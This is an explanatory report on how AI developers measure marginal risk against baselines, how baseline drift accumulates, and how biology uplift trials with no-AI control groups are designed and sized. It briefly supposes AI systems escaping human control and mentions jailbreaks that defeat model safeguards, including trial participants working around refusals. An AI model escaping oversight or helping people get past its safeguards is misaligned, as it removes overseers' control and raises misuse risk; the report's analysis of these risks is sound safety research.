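# Fixed baselines for judging AI risk: control groups, dated snapshots and absolute caps

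## Marginal risk, baselines and how they drift

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, reports in its survey *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. The frameworks concentrate on a few extreme harms, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI systems that act on their own against human intentions. To write a framework, a developer has to decide how much danger is too much, so it needs some way to measure danger.

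Absolute risk is the total risk of a given harm from every source. For an attack with a pathogen, that includes the risk from people with textbooks, laboratory training or AI models. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk at a chosen baseline, which is the state of the world or the set of tools the developer compares the model against. A figure for marginal risk means little without a stated baseline, because the same model can add a lot of risk compared with a search engine and almost none compared with last month's model.

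Under US aviation rules, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. This standard is absolute because it does not depend on how safe other aircraft are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with AI, where developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. These thresholds use ability as a proxy for risk, and developers often judge ability by how much it adds.

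### Why developers measure a difference

Part of the reason for using marginal risk is practical. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and there is little evidence from which to estimate their probability. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that a comparison can still be informative when nobody knows the underlying probabilities. In a simple model, the yearly risk of some attack is N × p × H, where N is the number of people who try, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and H is the harm from a success. Nobody knows N, and H is a guess. But if a new AI model changes only p, N and H cancel, so the ratio of the risk with the AI model to the risk without it equals the ratio of the two success rates, which a trial can estimate. That ratio is no longer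 enough if the AI model also changes N, for instance because more people try once the task looks feasible. Estimating how many deaths to expect still requires both N and H.

Businesses face the same difficulty in more ordinary settings. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) considers an organisation that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system but cannot score either against the right answers, because those answers arrive late, cost too much or will never be known. The paper proposes comparing the two systems with each other. It also notes that long-standing systems often count as safe merely by convention. That is a reason for some caution about the method, because any unmeasured faults in the existing system become part of the baseline.

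Some researchers try to calculate marginal risk in full. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without large language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much those models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) follows the same order for nine attack scenarios, from phishing to espionage. Its baseline assumes that attackers make no significant use of AI, and its marginal risk is the risk added when all of them use AI fully. For loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction, the baseline is zero because the risk doesn't exist without AI, so marginal and absolute risk are equal.

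The other reason is fairness. A model that repeats what a search engine returns gives an attacker nothing new, so it would be odd to restrict it for that. Under the Frontier Model Forum's test, a risk belongs in its members' frameworks only if the model does more than offer a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. Subtracting what people could already do seems right as long as "already" has a clear meaning.

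*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the concept as a licence for unacceptable risk-taking. One naive estimate in the discussion there is that, with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from any one should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. That holds when the risks are small and simply add, but it fails when each developer is dangerous alone. A reply disputes the estimate with the case of three developers at 80% each. If each has an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 99.2%. Without one of the developers it is still 96%, so each can truthfully put its own marginal contribution at 3.2 percentage points. The three contributions add up to less than a tenth of the total.

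### What developers compare with

The baselines in use differ in how much they can drift. The one furthest from present conditions is a world without any AI model, which researchers often approximate by giving the comparison group only internet access. Another is the state of the world at a past date, such as the tools available in a given year. OpenAI has used 2021 and Anthropic has used 2023. Some evaluators instead compare against human performance on the same task.

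A developer can also compare a new model with its own previous one. Williams and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, as an example. This comparison takes little extra work because the developer already has the older model and its test results. It is also the baseline that changes most often.

The last baseline is a competitor's model. In October 2025 Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with safety frameworks, and at least six of these (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right to relax safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent ones, on conditions that later sections describe. Microsoft's framework considers a model's uplift over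 currently available tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon's requires material uplift beyond public research or existing tools. Google DeepMind's allows weaker security for a model if its abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked Google DeepMind down on its definition of risk tolerance for letting such comparisons justify deployment. Some details of the October 2025 count are now out of date. Anthropic has since adopted a policy of reporting absolute risk even where its marginal risk is small, as the blogger thezvi describes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

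Meta's wording, as Williams and colleagues quote it, takes the logic of marginal risk furthest. A model reaches the company's "critical" threshold only if a specified threat scenario would not occur without that model. Read literally, this means that if two available models could each enable the same attack, neither is critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice. They compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can say the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

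Total risk can rise even when a developer honestly compares its model with an equally capable rival. Williams and colleagues argue that total misuse risk stays level only if attackers know about the rival's riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both models together. They doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely. Accidents, such as harmful health advice, increase with the number of people exposed, so a second lax model adds to them regardless of the first. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is roughly 2%.

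*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025), a workshop paper also titled *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Comparisons with the developer's previous model or with a competitor's are post-AI. The boundary between the two types is a matter of convention, since people already had capable chatbots in 2023, and Williams and colleagues describe the same reference point as the models available that year.

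Alaga and Chen read the developers' policies and report that companies are inconsistent in specifying which baseline they mean. They worry about a shift towards post-AI baselines, under which each new model looks incrementally safe while the models' combined risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind their risk judgements, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it is unacceptably high. Developers could still use post-AI baselines under these recommendations. Disclosure would at least let outsiders add up the increments. Preparing to reduce aggregate risk is more demanding, because somebody has to track the total and decide beforehand what level is too high.

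### Ten small steps

Baseline drift occurs when developers add released models to the baseline, which raises it, so they compare later models with a riskier world. As an invented example, suppose that a novice without AI succeeds at some dangerous laboratory task 2% of the time, and that each new model multiplies the success rate by 1.25. Suppose also that every developer tests its model against the one released just before, and releases it if the success rate rises by no more than 30%. Every model passes because each raises the rate by 25%, but after n releases the rate is 2% × 1.25ⁿ, or about 18.6% after ten.

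| Release | Success rate | Against the previous model | Against no AI | Limit of twice the no-AI rate (4%) | Cap at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 2.5% | × 1.25 | × 1.25 | passes | passes |
| 2 | 3.1% | × 1.25 | × 1.56 | passes | passes |
| 3 | 3.9% | × 1.25 | × 1.95 | passes | passes |
| 4 | 4.9% | × 1.25 | × 2.44 | fails | passes |
| 5 | 6.1% | × 1.25 | × 3.05 | fails | fails |
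| 10 | 18.6% | × 1.25 | × 9.31 | fails | fails |

The third column never changes, so a developer who looks only at that column will never see a reason to stop. A limit of twice the original rate stops the fourth release, and a cap at 5% stops the fifth. In either case, the developer who has to stop has added no more, in proportion, than each earlier developer, and its model would have passed if it had been released first.

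A limit on the increase in percentage points is better than a limit on the ratio, but it still does not prevent drift. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, illustrate a risk threshold with a rule that the likelihood of some harm must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. In the example, the steps grow from half a point at the first release to 3.7 points at the tenth, so a limit of one point per release would stop the fifth. But developers could take smaller steps, and ten releases that each add half a point bring the rate from 2% to 7%.

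Drift therefore requires both a moving baseline and an allowance for added risk. European transport regulation has a moving baseline but no such allowance. Under its GAMAB principle (from the French for "globally at least as good"), a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so each new train or signalling system can move the baseline only towards safety. Ziosi and colleagues compare GAMAB with marginal risk in AI. The two are similar, but an AI developer that permits a small increase in risk each time keeps the moving baseline without the rule that stops risk from rising. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

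A moving baseline also makes each step hard to detect. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions (5% significance, 80% power), a trial would need about 13,800 people in each group to tell a 2.5% success rate from a 2% one, but only about 50 to tell the tenth model's 18.6% from the original 2%. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, touch on this problem when they discuss whether the average estimate of uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval should fall below a threshold. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they want a larger sample. A developer who compares neighbouring models and finds no significant difference may have run too small a trial. Ten such findings in a row are compatible with the whole rise in the table.

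### Releases that nobody can undo

Drift would matter less if it were reversible. Regulators or developers who noticed that total risk had climbed too far could withdraw the latest models and return to an earlier level. Raman and colleagues explain that this works only for some models. A developer that keeps its model's parameters private and sells access over the internet can shut off that access quickly. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone can run or modify the model and nobody can recall it.

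If the sixth of the ten releases were open-weight and the others closed, the authorities could cut the success rate from 18.6% to 7.6% by ordering the closed models withdrawn. They could not cut it further this way, because the open-weight model could not be recalled. The next developer to compare its model with the best one available would start from 7.6% and could raise the rate by another quarter.

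Raman and colleagues see value in comparing a new model with other available models to assess the marginal risk of releasing it, but they object to making that the only comparison. With investment and releases increasing every year, they write, using existing models as a baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". They object most strongly to a developer judging each open-weight release against its own previous one, which they call a slippery slope and bad risk management. The example above grows exponentially because each step multiplies the one before. They also advise developers to set thresholds for open-weight models well below human expert level, perhaps halfway to it, and they reject the idea that unmitigated risk in some field excuses a similarly risky model.

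Part of this advice has support from a developer that releases open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes open-weight release as "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Fixes reach only users who choose to install them, and once somebody has removed a model's safeguards, the altered copy can spread as easily as the original. The paper concludes that the evaluation thresholds that trigger precautions should be lower for open-weight models.

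They expect the misuse risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes a good deal of computing power and expertise. A novice may therefore gain less from the release of such a model than assumed in the table. They also observe that openness helps defenders, who can inspect a model and run it on their own machines to look for vulnerabilities. If defences improve enough, a floor under attackers' success rate need not be a floor under absolute risk.

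Open models also catch up with closed ones quickly. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models trail the leading closed American ones by just over four months. The estimate is for general ability, and dangerous abilities might lag by more. If they lag by the same amount, a developer's power to withdraw a closed model protects the baseline for about four months.

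### The industry's case for and against a fixed standard

The companies know about drift. The Frontier Model Forum, which then included all six companies that Williams and colleagues list, uses "risk creep" to describe several models that each stay under the threshold for added risk but together produce a large increase. It adds that an irresponsible company might shift the baseline for everyone else by releasing a risky model. Williams and colleagues call the result a race to the bottom, in which the least careful developer sets the industry's standard.

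The Forum also objects to the alternative, which it calls a static historical standard. Developers would fix a level of risk at one point in time, such as 2023, and never adjust it. This gives a clear and consistent benchmark, but a company that keeps to it while others proceed with weaker safeguards puts itself at a disadvantage. The Forum doubts that developers could sustain such a standard without industry-wide or international rules. In the ten-release example, suppose that only the maker of the fourth model observes the limit of twice the original rate. Holding its model back adds very little safety, because its competitors carry on and the success rate keeps climbing, perhaps one release later than it otherwise would.

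The companies making this argument would bear the cost, so it deserves close examination, but their interest does not make it wrong. It is strongest against one company acting alone and much weaker against a rule that binds all developers.

The Forum's other objection, that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, would remain even under a binding rule. Suppose that better teaching videos and cheaper equipment raise the novice's success rate without AI from 2% to 3%. A limit fixed at 4%, twice the old rate, would now stop the second release, at 4.7%, although the two models together have multiplied the current no-AI rate by only 1.56.

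The Forum leaves the matter open. It suggests that developers could commit to safeguards as strict as the current industry standard and share enough information to show it. That would deter a company from falling behind its peers, but the commitment would weaken if the industry's standard did. The baseline can also shift in the Forum's more recent work. Its draft severity scale for jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards, gives no points for capability gain to a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing models and tools. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes that a zero in 2026 may not mean the same as a zero in 2028.

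### Three anchors and two costs

An anchor is a reference point that does not change with later releases. Developers, researchers and regulators have used or proposed three kinds: control groups, dated snapshots and absolute caps. Each keeps something different fixed.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a given AI model than a comparison group does. In an uplift trial, the no-AI control group does the same task without AI, usually with ordinary internet access. Researchers recruit a new control group for each trial, so its results also reflect changes unrelated to AI. Once the teaching videos have raised the unaided rate to 3%, a new control group scores 3%. Twice that is 6%, and the limit again stops the fourth release.

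A dated snapshot is a fixed baseline consisting of the tools or models available at a stated date. It does not require people to work without AI today, but somebody has to establish what the older tools could do, and every outside change since that date counts against later developers. An absolute cap is a limit on total risk that applies however small one release's contribution is, like the 5% line in the table. With the unaided rate at 3%, that cap would stop the third release, as intended, because a cap counts harm from every source. Numerical caps have been proposed for AI, and they require a decision about how to divide the risk allowed under the limit.

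All three can make a comparison less realistic, meaning less like the world in which people will use the model. A control group barred from using AI becomes less representative of ordinary life as AI spreads. Comparing a new model with a 2021 toolkit reveals little about what an attacker would do in 2026 without that model, since the attacker would probably use an older model. A post-AI baseline is more realistic, but it drifts because it changes with the tools attackers have.

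An anchor can also burden later developers by restricting them because of risk that earlier releases have already added. In the example, the maker of the fourth model bears this burden. A company that keeps to an anchor while its rivals ignore it bears a slightly different form of the burden. A control group or a snapshot creates the burden only when a developer or a regulator attaches a limit to the measurement, and the burden grows with every release that uses up part of the allowance.

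## The no-AI control group in biology uplift trials

The best-documented uplift trials of dangerous abilities are in biology, where developers worry that a model could help an untrained person make a weapon. The design comes from medicine. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both groups the same task. The control group may use the internet, and the other group may use the internet and an AI model. Because assignment is random, large groups should start out about equally skilled, so a wide gap in their results probably comes from the model.

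Write p₀ for the control group's success rate and p₁ for the AI group's. Researchers report uplift as a difference or as a ratio:

- difference = p₁ − p₀
- ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

If an AI model raises the success rate from 2% to 4%, the ratio is 2 and the difference is 2 percentage points. If it raises the rate from 30% to 60%, the ratio is still 2 but the difference is 30 points. In the simple model of yearly risk (attempts × chance of success × harm), the ratio is the factor by which risk grows, so risk doubles in both examples. But 100 attempts produce 2 extra successes in the first example and 30 in the second. To work out the number of extra successes, a reader therefore needs the control group's success rate, p₀, as well as the ratio.

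The no-AI control group is a fixed baseline because new model releases don't change what its members may use. Anthropic has given a different reason for comparing AI with the internet, which is that researchers should measure AI against the "most easily accessible alternative". That was reasonable when few people used chatbots. By 2026 the most accessible alternative to a new model is probably an older one, so the argument now supports a baseline that includes existing AI models. The better reason to keep a no-AI group is that comparing against it shows how much all AI models together have added.

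### Trials of written plans

The early trials asked for written answers and involved no laboratory work. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes one with 100 people. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half had taken at least one university course in biology. In each group, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Everyone answered questions on five research tasks in supervised sessions of up to five hours, and outside experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

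On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the many comparisons, although according to a footnote, the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only that. With 25 people in a group, a trial can reliably detect only a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. Some of the difference between the experts' and students' gains may come from the versions of the model they used. The experts had one that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent time trying to get round its refusals.

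In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study from the research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had twelve teams of three play attackers and write a plan over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had one of two AI models from the summer of 2023. Specialists scored the plans on a nine-point scale. Teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average, and the published statistics imply a 95% interval for the difference from about −1.2 to +0.8.

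The control group in this exercise had only four teams. The lowest-scoring team spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario. Without that team, the control average would be 3.70 instead of 3.52, a change nearly as large as the measured effect of AI.

Mouton and colleagues also gave one scenario to three extra teams with different backgrounds. A team with long experience of language models scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams, while a team with little knowledge of either biology or language models scored 1.25 with the same model. The experienced team's score is somewhat inflated because its plan skipped a review stage that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, drew attention to this weakness, since who was on a team seemed to matter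 more than whether it had AI. Mouton and colleagues attribute the experienced team's success mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature.

Both studies tested models from 2023, so they are outdated as evidence about AI, but they still show how much the results of a trial with a control group can depend on a few people.

Anthropic reported a clearer effect in May 2025 in the system card (safety report) it published with Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, and a group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%. Anthropic put the uplift at 2.53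 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. The percentages are quality scores, not success rates, and every participant made at least one mistake that would have stopped the plan from working.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but close enough that the company said it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards. This caution fits the statistics, because the range for the ratio includes 2.8 under either reading of ± 13%. The range is roughly 1.4 to 4.4 if ± 13% is a 95% range for each average, and roughly 1.8 to 3.6 if it is the standard deviation of individual marks.

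The control group's score also limits how large the ratio can be. Nobody can score above 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ p₀, which is 4 when the control group scores 25%. No model could have reached the 5-times line in this trial, however dangerous. If the control group had scored more than 36%, even perfect plans would have stayed below 2.8. Anyone who sets a limit as a ratio should check that the control group's score is low enough for the ratio to exceed that limit.

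### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Written plans leave out the manual skill that laboratory work requires. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report what they describe as the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with such work. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that used non-pathogenic materials and together stood in for a more dangerous procedure. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions. The control group of 76 had only the internet, while the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

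The main measure was completion of all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the control group (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points and the ratio is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The interval is consistent with any effect from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about two and a half.

Other measures favoured the AI group. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 stages and found the AI group ahead at 21. A statistical model that combined all the tasks put the ratio for a typical task at 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that model after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the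 main result. Together, though, these measures suggest that AI gave a modest benefit that the main measure was too coarse to show.

| Trial | Control group | What the control group could use | Measured effect of AI | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 25 experts, 25 students | Internet without generative AI, including AI search | +0.88 (experts), +0.25 (students), out of 10 | Not significant after adjustment |
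| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 4 teams of three | English-language internet, no dark web, no printed sources | −0.22 on a nine-point scale | About −1.2 to +0.8 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | 8–10 people | Basic internet resources | Average mark 25% → 63%, ratio 2.53 | About 1.4 to 4.4, if ± is a 95% range |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | 76 novices | Internet without AI, email, messaging or posting on forums | Success rate 6.6% → 5.2%, ratio 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

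"Internet only" meant something different in each trial. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the control group could read discussion forums but not post questions, and the researchers blocked email to prevent outside help. This separates the effect of AI from that of human help. But a real novice without AI could ask other people, and if a person's advice can replace a model's, the trial overstates what AI adds in ordinary conditions.

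The choice of participants matters as much, because students and biologists with doctorates have different unaided rates, so a limit of twice the unaided rate is different for each group. A regulator can learn little about one group from a trial of the other. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot experiment, recommends recruiting varied participants and recording their backgrounds, but warns that variety requires many more people.

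Two later sources show a larger effect on written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had several AI models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI group was 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". No laboratory trial on the scale of Hong and colleagues' trial appears to have tested 2026 models, so the strongest evidence on hands-on work is more than a year old.

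Even a precise laboratory result does not directly measure risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Simply multiplying the risk by the uplift would make an outbreak five times as likely. A smaller increase makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles, or if some outbreaks have causes that AI assistance does not affect.

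### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Outside forecasters expected 12% and 27%. Only 6.6% of the control group actually finished, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

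The standard formula for the number of people in each group, n, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For success rates of 5% and 10%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375 and the squared gap is 0.0025, so n is about 430 people per group. The trial by Hong and colleagues had fewer than a fifth as many in each group.

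| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 55 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 |

Every row shows a doubling of the success rate. Detecting it takes more participants as success becomes rarer, so the trials that need the fewest participants are on tasks that many novices can already do, which are usually the least worrying ones.

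Showing that a model adds little takes even more people. If the true success rate is 5% in both groups, a developer would need about 620 people per group to have an 80% chance of getting a 95% interval that excludes a doubling. A developer that only needs to find no significant difference has no reason to recruit that many. OpenAI recognised the problem in 2024, noting that common statistical methods guard against false alarms, whereas in this field a missed danger may do far more harm. Raman and colleagues discuss the option of requiring the upper end of the interval to fall below the limit. Such a rule would give the developer a reason to pay for a bigger trial.

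The pilot paper considers a different goal, seeing whether AI ever enables a rare success. If such successes occur about 1% of the time, it suggests at least 100 people in the AI group as a reasonable start. With 100 people, the chance of at least one success is 63%, so more than a third of such trials would have none.

Researchers can get more information from fewer people by grading partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 stages. But partial progress is less closely linked to harm. Someone who gets two stages further and still fails has not made anything dangerous, though they might with another month.

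Large trials also take time. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions on 22 August 2025 and published on 18 February 2026. In roughly the last quarter of the trial, the researchers changed the treatment by also giving the AI group two newly released models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and then Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, observes that in-depth studies often do not fit commercial release cycles.

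### AI inside the control group

A control group is a reliable baseline only if its members don't use AI. When some of them do, researchers call it contamination. If a share c of the control group gets the full benefit of a model, the group's success rate rises from p₀ to p₀ + c(p₁ − p₀), and the gap between the groups shrinks by the same share. If the true success rates are 5% without AI and 10% with it, and a fifth of the control group uses AI, the control group's rate becomes 6%, the measured ratio falls from 2 to 1.67, and the trial needs about 720 people per group to detect the gap. If half use it, the ratio falls to 1.33 and the trial needs about 2,000 people per group.

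As models spread, more of the control group may use them. The baseline can then drift again, and the measured uplift can fall while the models improve.

Some of this exposure is accidental. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI answers and that web pages increasingly contain text written by AI. It suggests barring the control group from some search engines or websites. Hong and colleagues used firewalls on the network and on each laptop to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Blocking AI-written pages is harder because there is no reliable list of them.

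Participants can also break the rules on purpose, because they can open a chatbot at home, whereas volunteers in a drug trial usually can't buy the experimental drug. OpenAI threatened to disqualify anyone in its control group who used generative AI, and it had a supervisor watch the experts' screens and confiscate their phones. This supervision is practical for five hours but not for eight weeks. Hong and colleagues instead forbade study outside the sessions and asked about it afterwards. Four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI, in no more than a quarter of sessions, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. If the admissions are complete, about 1% of the group's sessions involved AI.

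A firewall can't remove what people learned from AI before the trial began. In 2024, about half of the students in OpenAI's trial already used language models every day. OpenAI found no effect of earlier use on accuracy, though its groups were too small to settle the question. Someone who has studied biology with a chatbot brings that knowledge into the control group and raises its score. The opposite error is also possible. People who have always worked with AI may search and read less well without it than similar people did in 2021, and their low scores would make AI look more helpful than it is. Some people now refuse to work without AI, a problem METR had with software developers, as the next section describes.

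People also behave differently when they know which group they are in. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes resentful demoralisation, where people without AI become discouraged and try less, from compensatory rivalry, where they try harder to make up for not having it. Discouragement inflates the measured uplift and rivalry reduces it. Drug trials limit both effects with placebos, but there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot.

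Demoralisation in the control group probably did not distort the laboratory trial's result much. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped them. This might have discouraged the control group, but both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout. Both also rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

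### Control groups from different years

Researchers recruit a new control group for each trial, and these groups may differ too much for the results to be read as a trend. The internet changes, participants arrive with different experience, and researchers revise the tasks and the marking. Anthropic had tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 in an earlier round, and when Deloitte updated its marking scheme, Anthropic restated that model's uplift as 1.53 times under the new scheme. Without that correction, part of any change between the two rounds would have come from the marking.

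Uplift ratios can be misleading when compared across years, even if each is computed correctly. Suppose plans written with AI earn 60% in two successive years, while the control group's mark rises from 20% to 30% because of AI answers in search results. The uplift falls from 3 times to 2 times. A limit of 2.8 would stop the model in the first year and allow it in the second, although the plans are equally good. Outsiders could notice this if the control group's raw score were published beside the ratio, or if both years' control groups were given a few identical tasks.

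A developer could avoid the expense of a new control group by reusing an old group's result as a dated snapshot. AI can't leak into that result any further, but the comparison is no longer randomized. Any change since the old trial, such as better instruments or a different pool of volunteers, will therefore look like an effect of the new model.

### A third group

A trial with one no-AI group and one AI group measures the total effect of AI but not how much the latest release added. A trial that compares only two models measures the addition but hides the total. Researchers can get both with three groups: one without AI, one with the best existing model and one with the new model. If their success rates are p₀, pₑ and pₙ, then:

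- anchored uplift = pₙ ÷ p₀
- marginal uplift = pₙ ÷ pₑ
- anchored uplift = marginal uplift × (pₑ ÷ p₀)

The last line separates what the new model adds from what earlier models added. In the example of ten releases, a developer testing the fourth model would find a marginal uplift of 1.25 and an anchored uplift of 2.44, of which earlier releases account for a factor of 1.95. The groups should ideally be able to combine tools, so that people with the new model also have the existing one, because a real attacker could use both.

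Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two biology uplift trials. In the virology trial, according to the notes *Claude Mythos Preview*, plans by people with only the internet averaged 11.6 critical failures, compared with 6.5 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 for people using Mythos Preview. A second set of notes, *RSP Evaluations*, gives 6.6 for Opus 4.6. If all three groups took part in the same round, Mythos Preview cut critical failures by about a third compared with Opus 4.6 and by nearly two thirds compared with no AI. Publishing only the comparison with Opus 4.6 would leave out the 44% cut that Opus 4.6 had already made.

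In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic declined to treat one biology test as strong evidence of safety because it judged the result by whether the new model did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7. It warned that such comparisons risk a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold. A no-AI group in the same trial would show the accumulated change.

The three comparisons need very different numbers of people. Suppose the success rates are 5% without AI, 10% with the best existing model and 12.5% with the new one. Distinguishing 12.5% from 5% takes about 220 people per group, but distinguishing 12.5% from 10% takes about 2,500. A developer with 220 people in each group would get a sound figure for anchored uplift and a rough one for marginal uplift. That is enough for a limit on total AI uplift, because the decision depends on the anchored figure. A developer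 who wants to argue that its own release adds almost nothing needs the larger trial. Testing three comparisons instead of one also raises the chance of a false alarm, and the simplest correction requires about a third more people in each group.

If the groups are equal in size, adding a no-AI control group to a trial with two other groups increases the number of participants by half. A written exercise like Anthropic's would need ten more people for two days. A laboratory trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran would need 76 more people for 39 four-hour sessions, or about 11,900 hours of paid time. At an illustrative $25 an hour, their pay would be about $300,000, not counting equipment, supervision and laboratory space. Pay for a group of 430 would be about $1.7 million. Large developers can afford this more easily than small ones, but few developers had run any such trial by the middle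 of 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six companies it covers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

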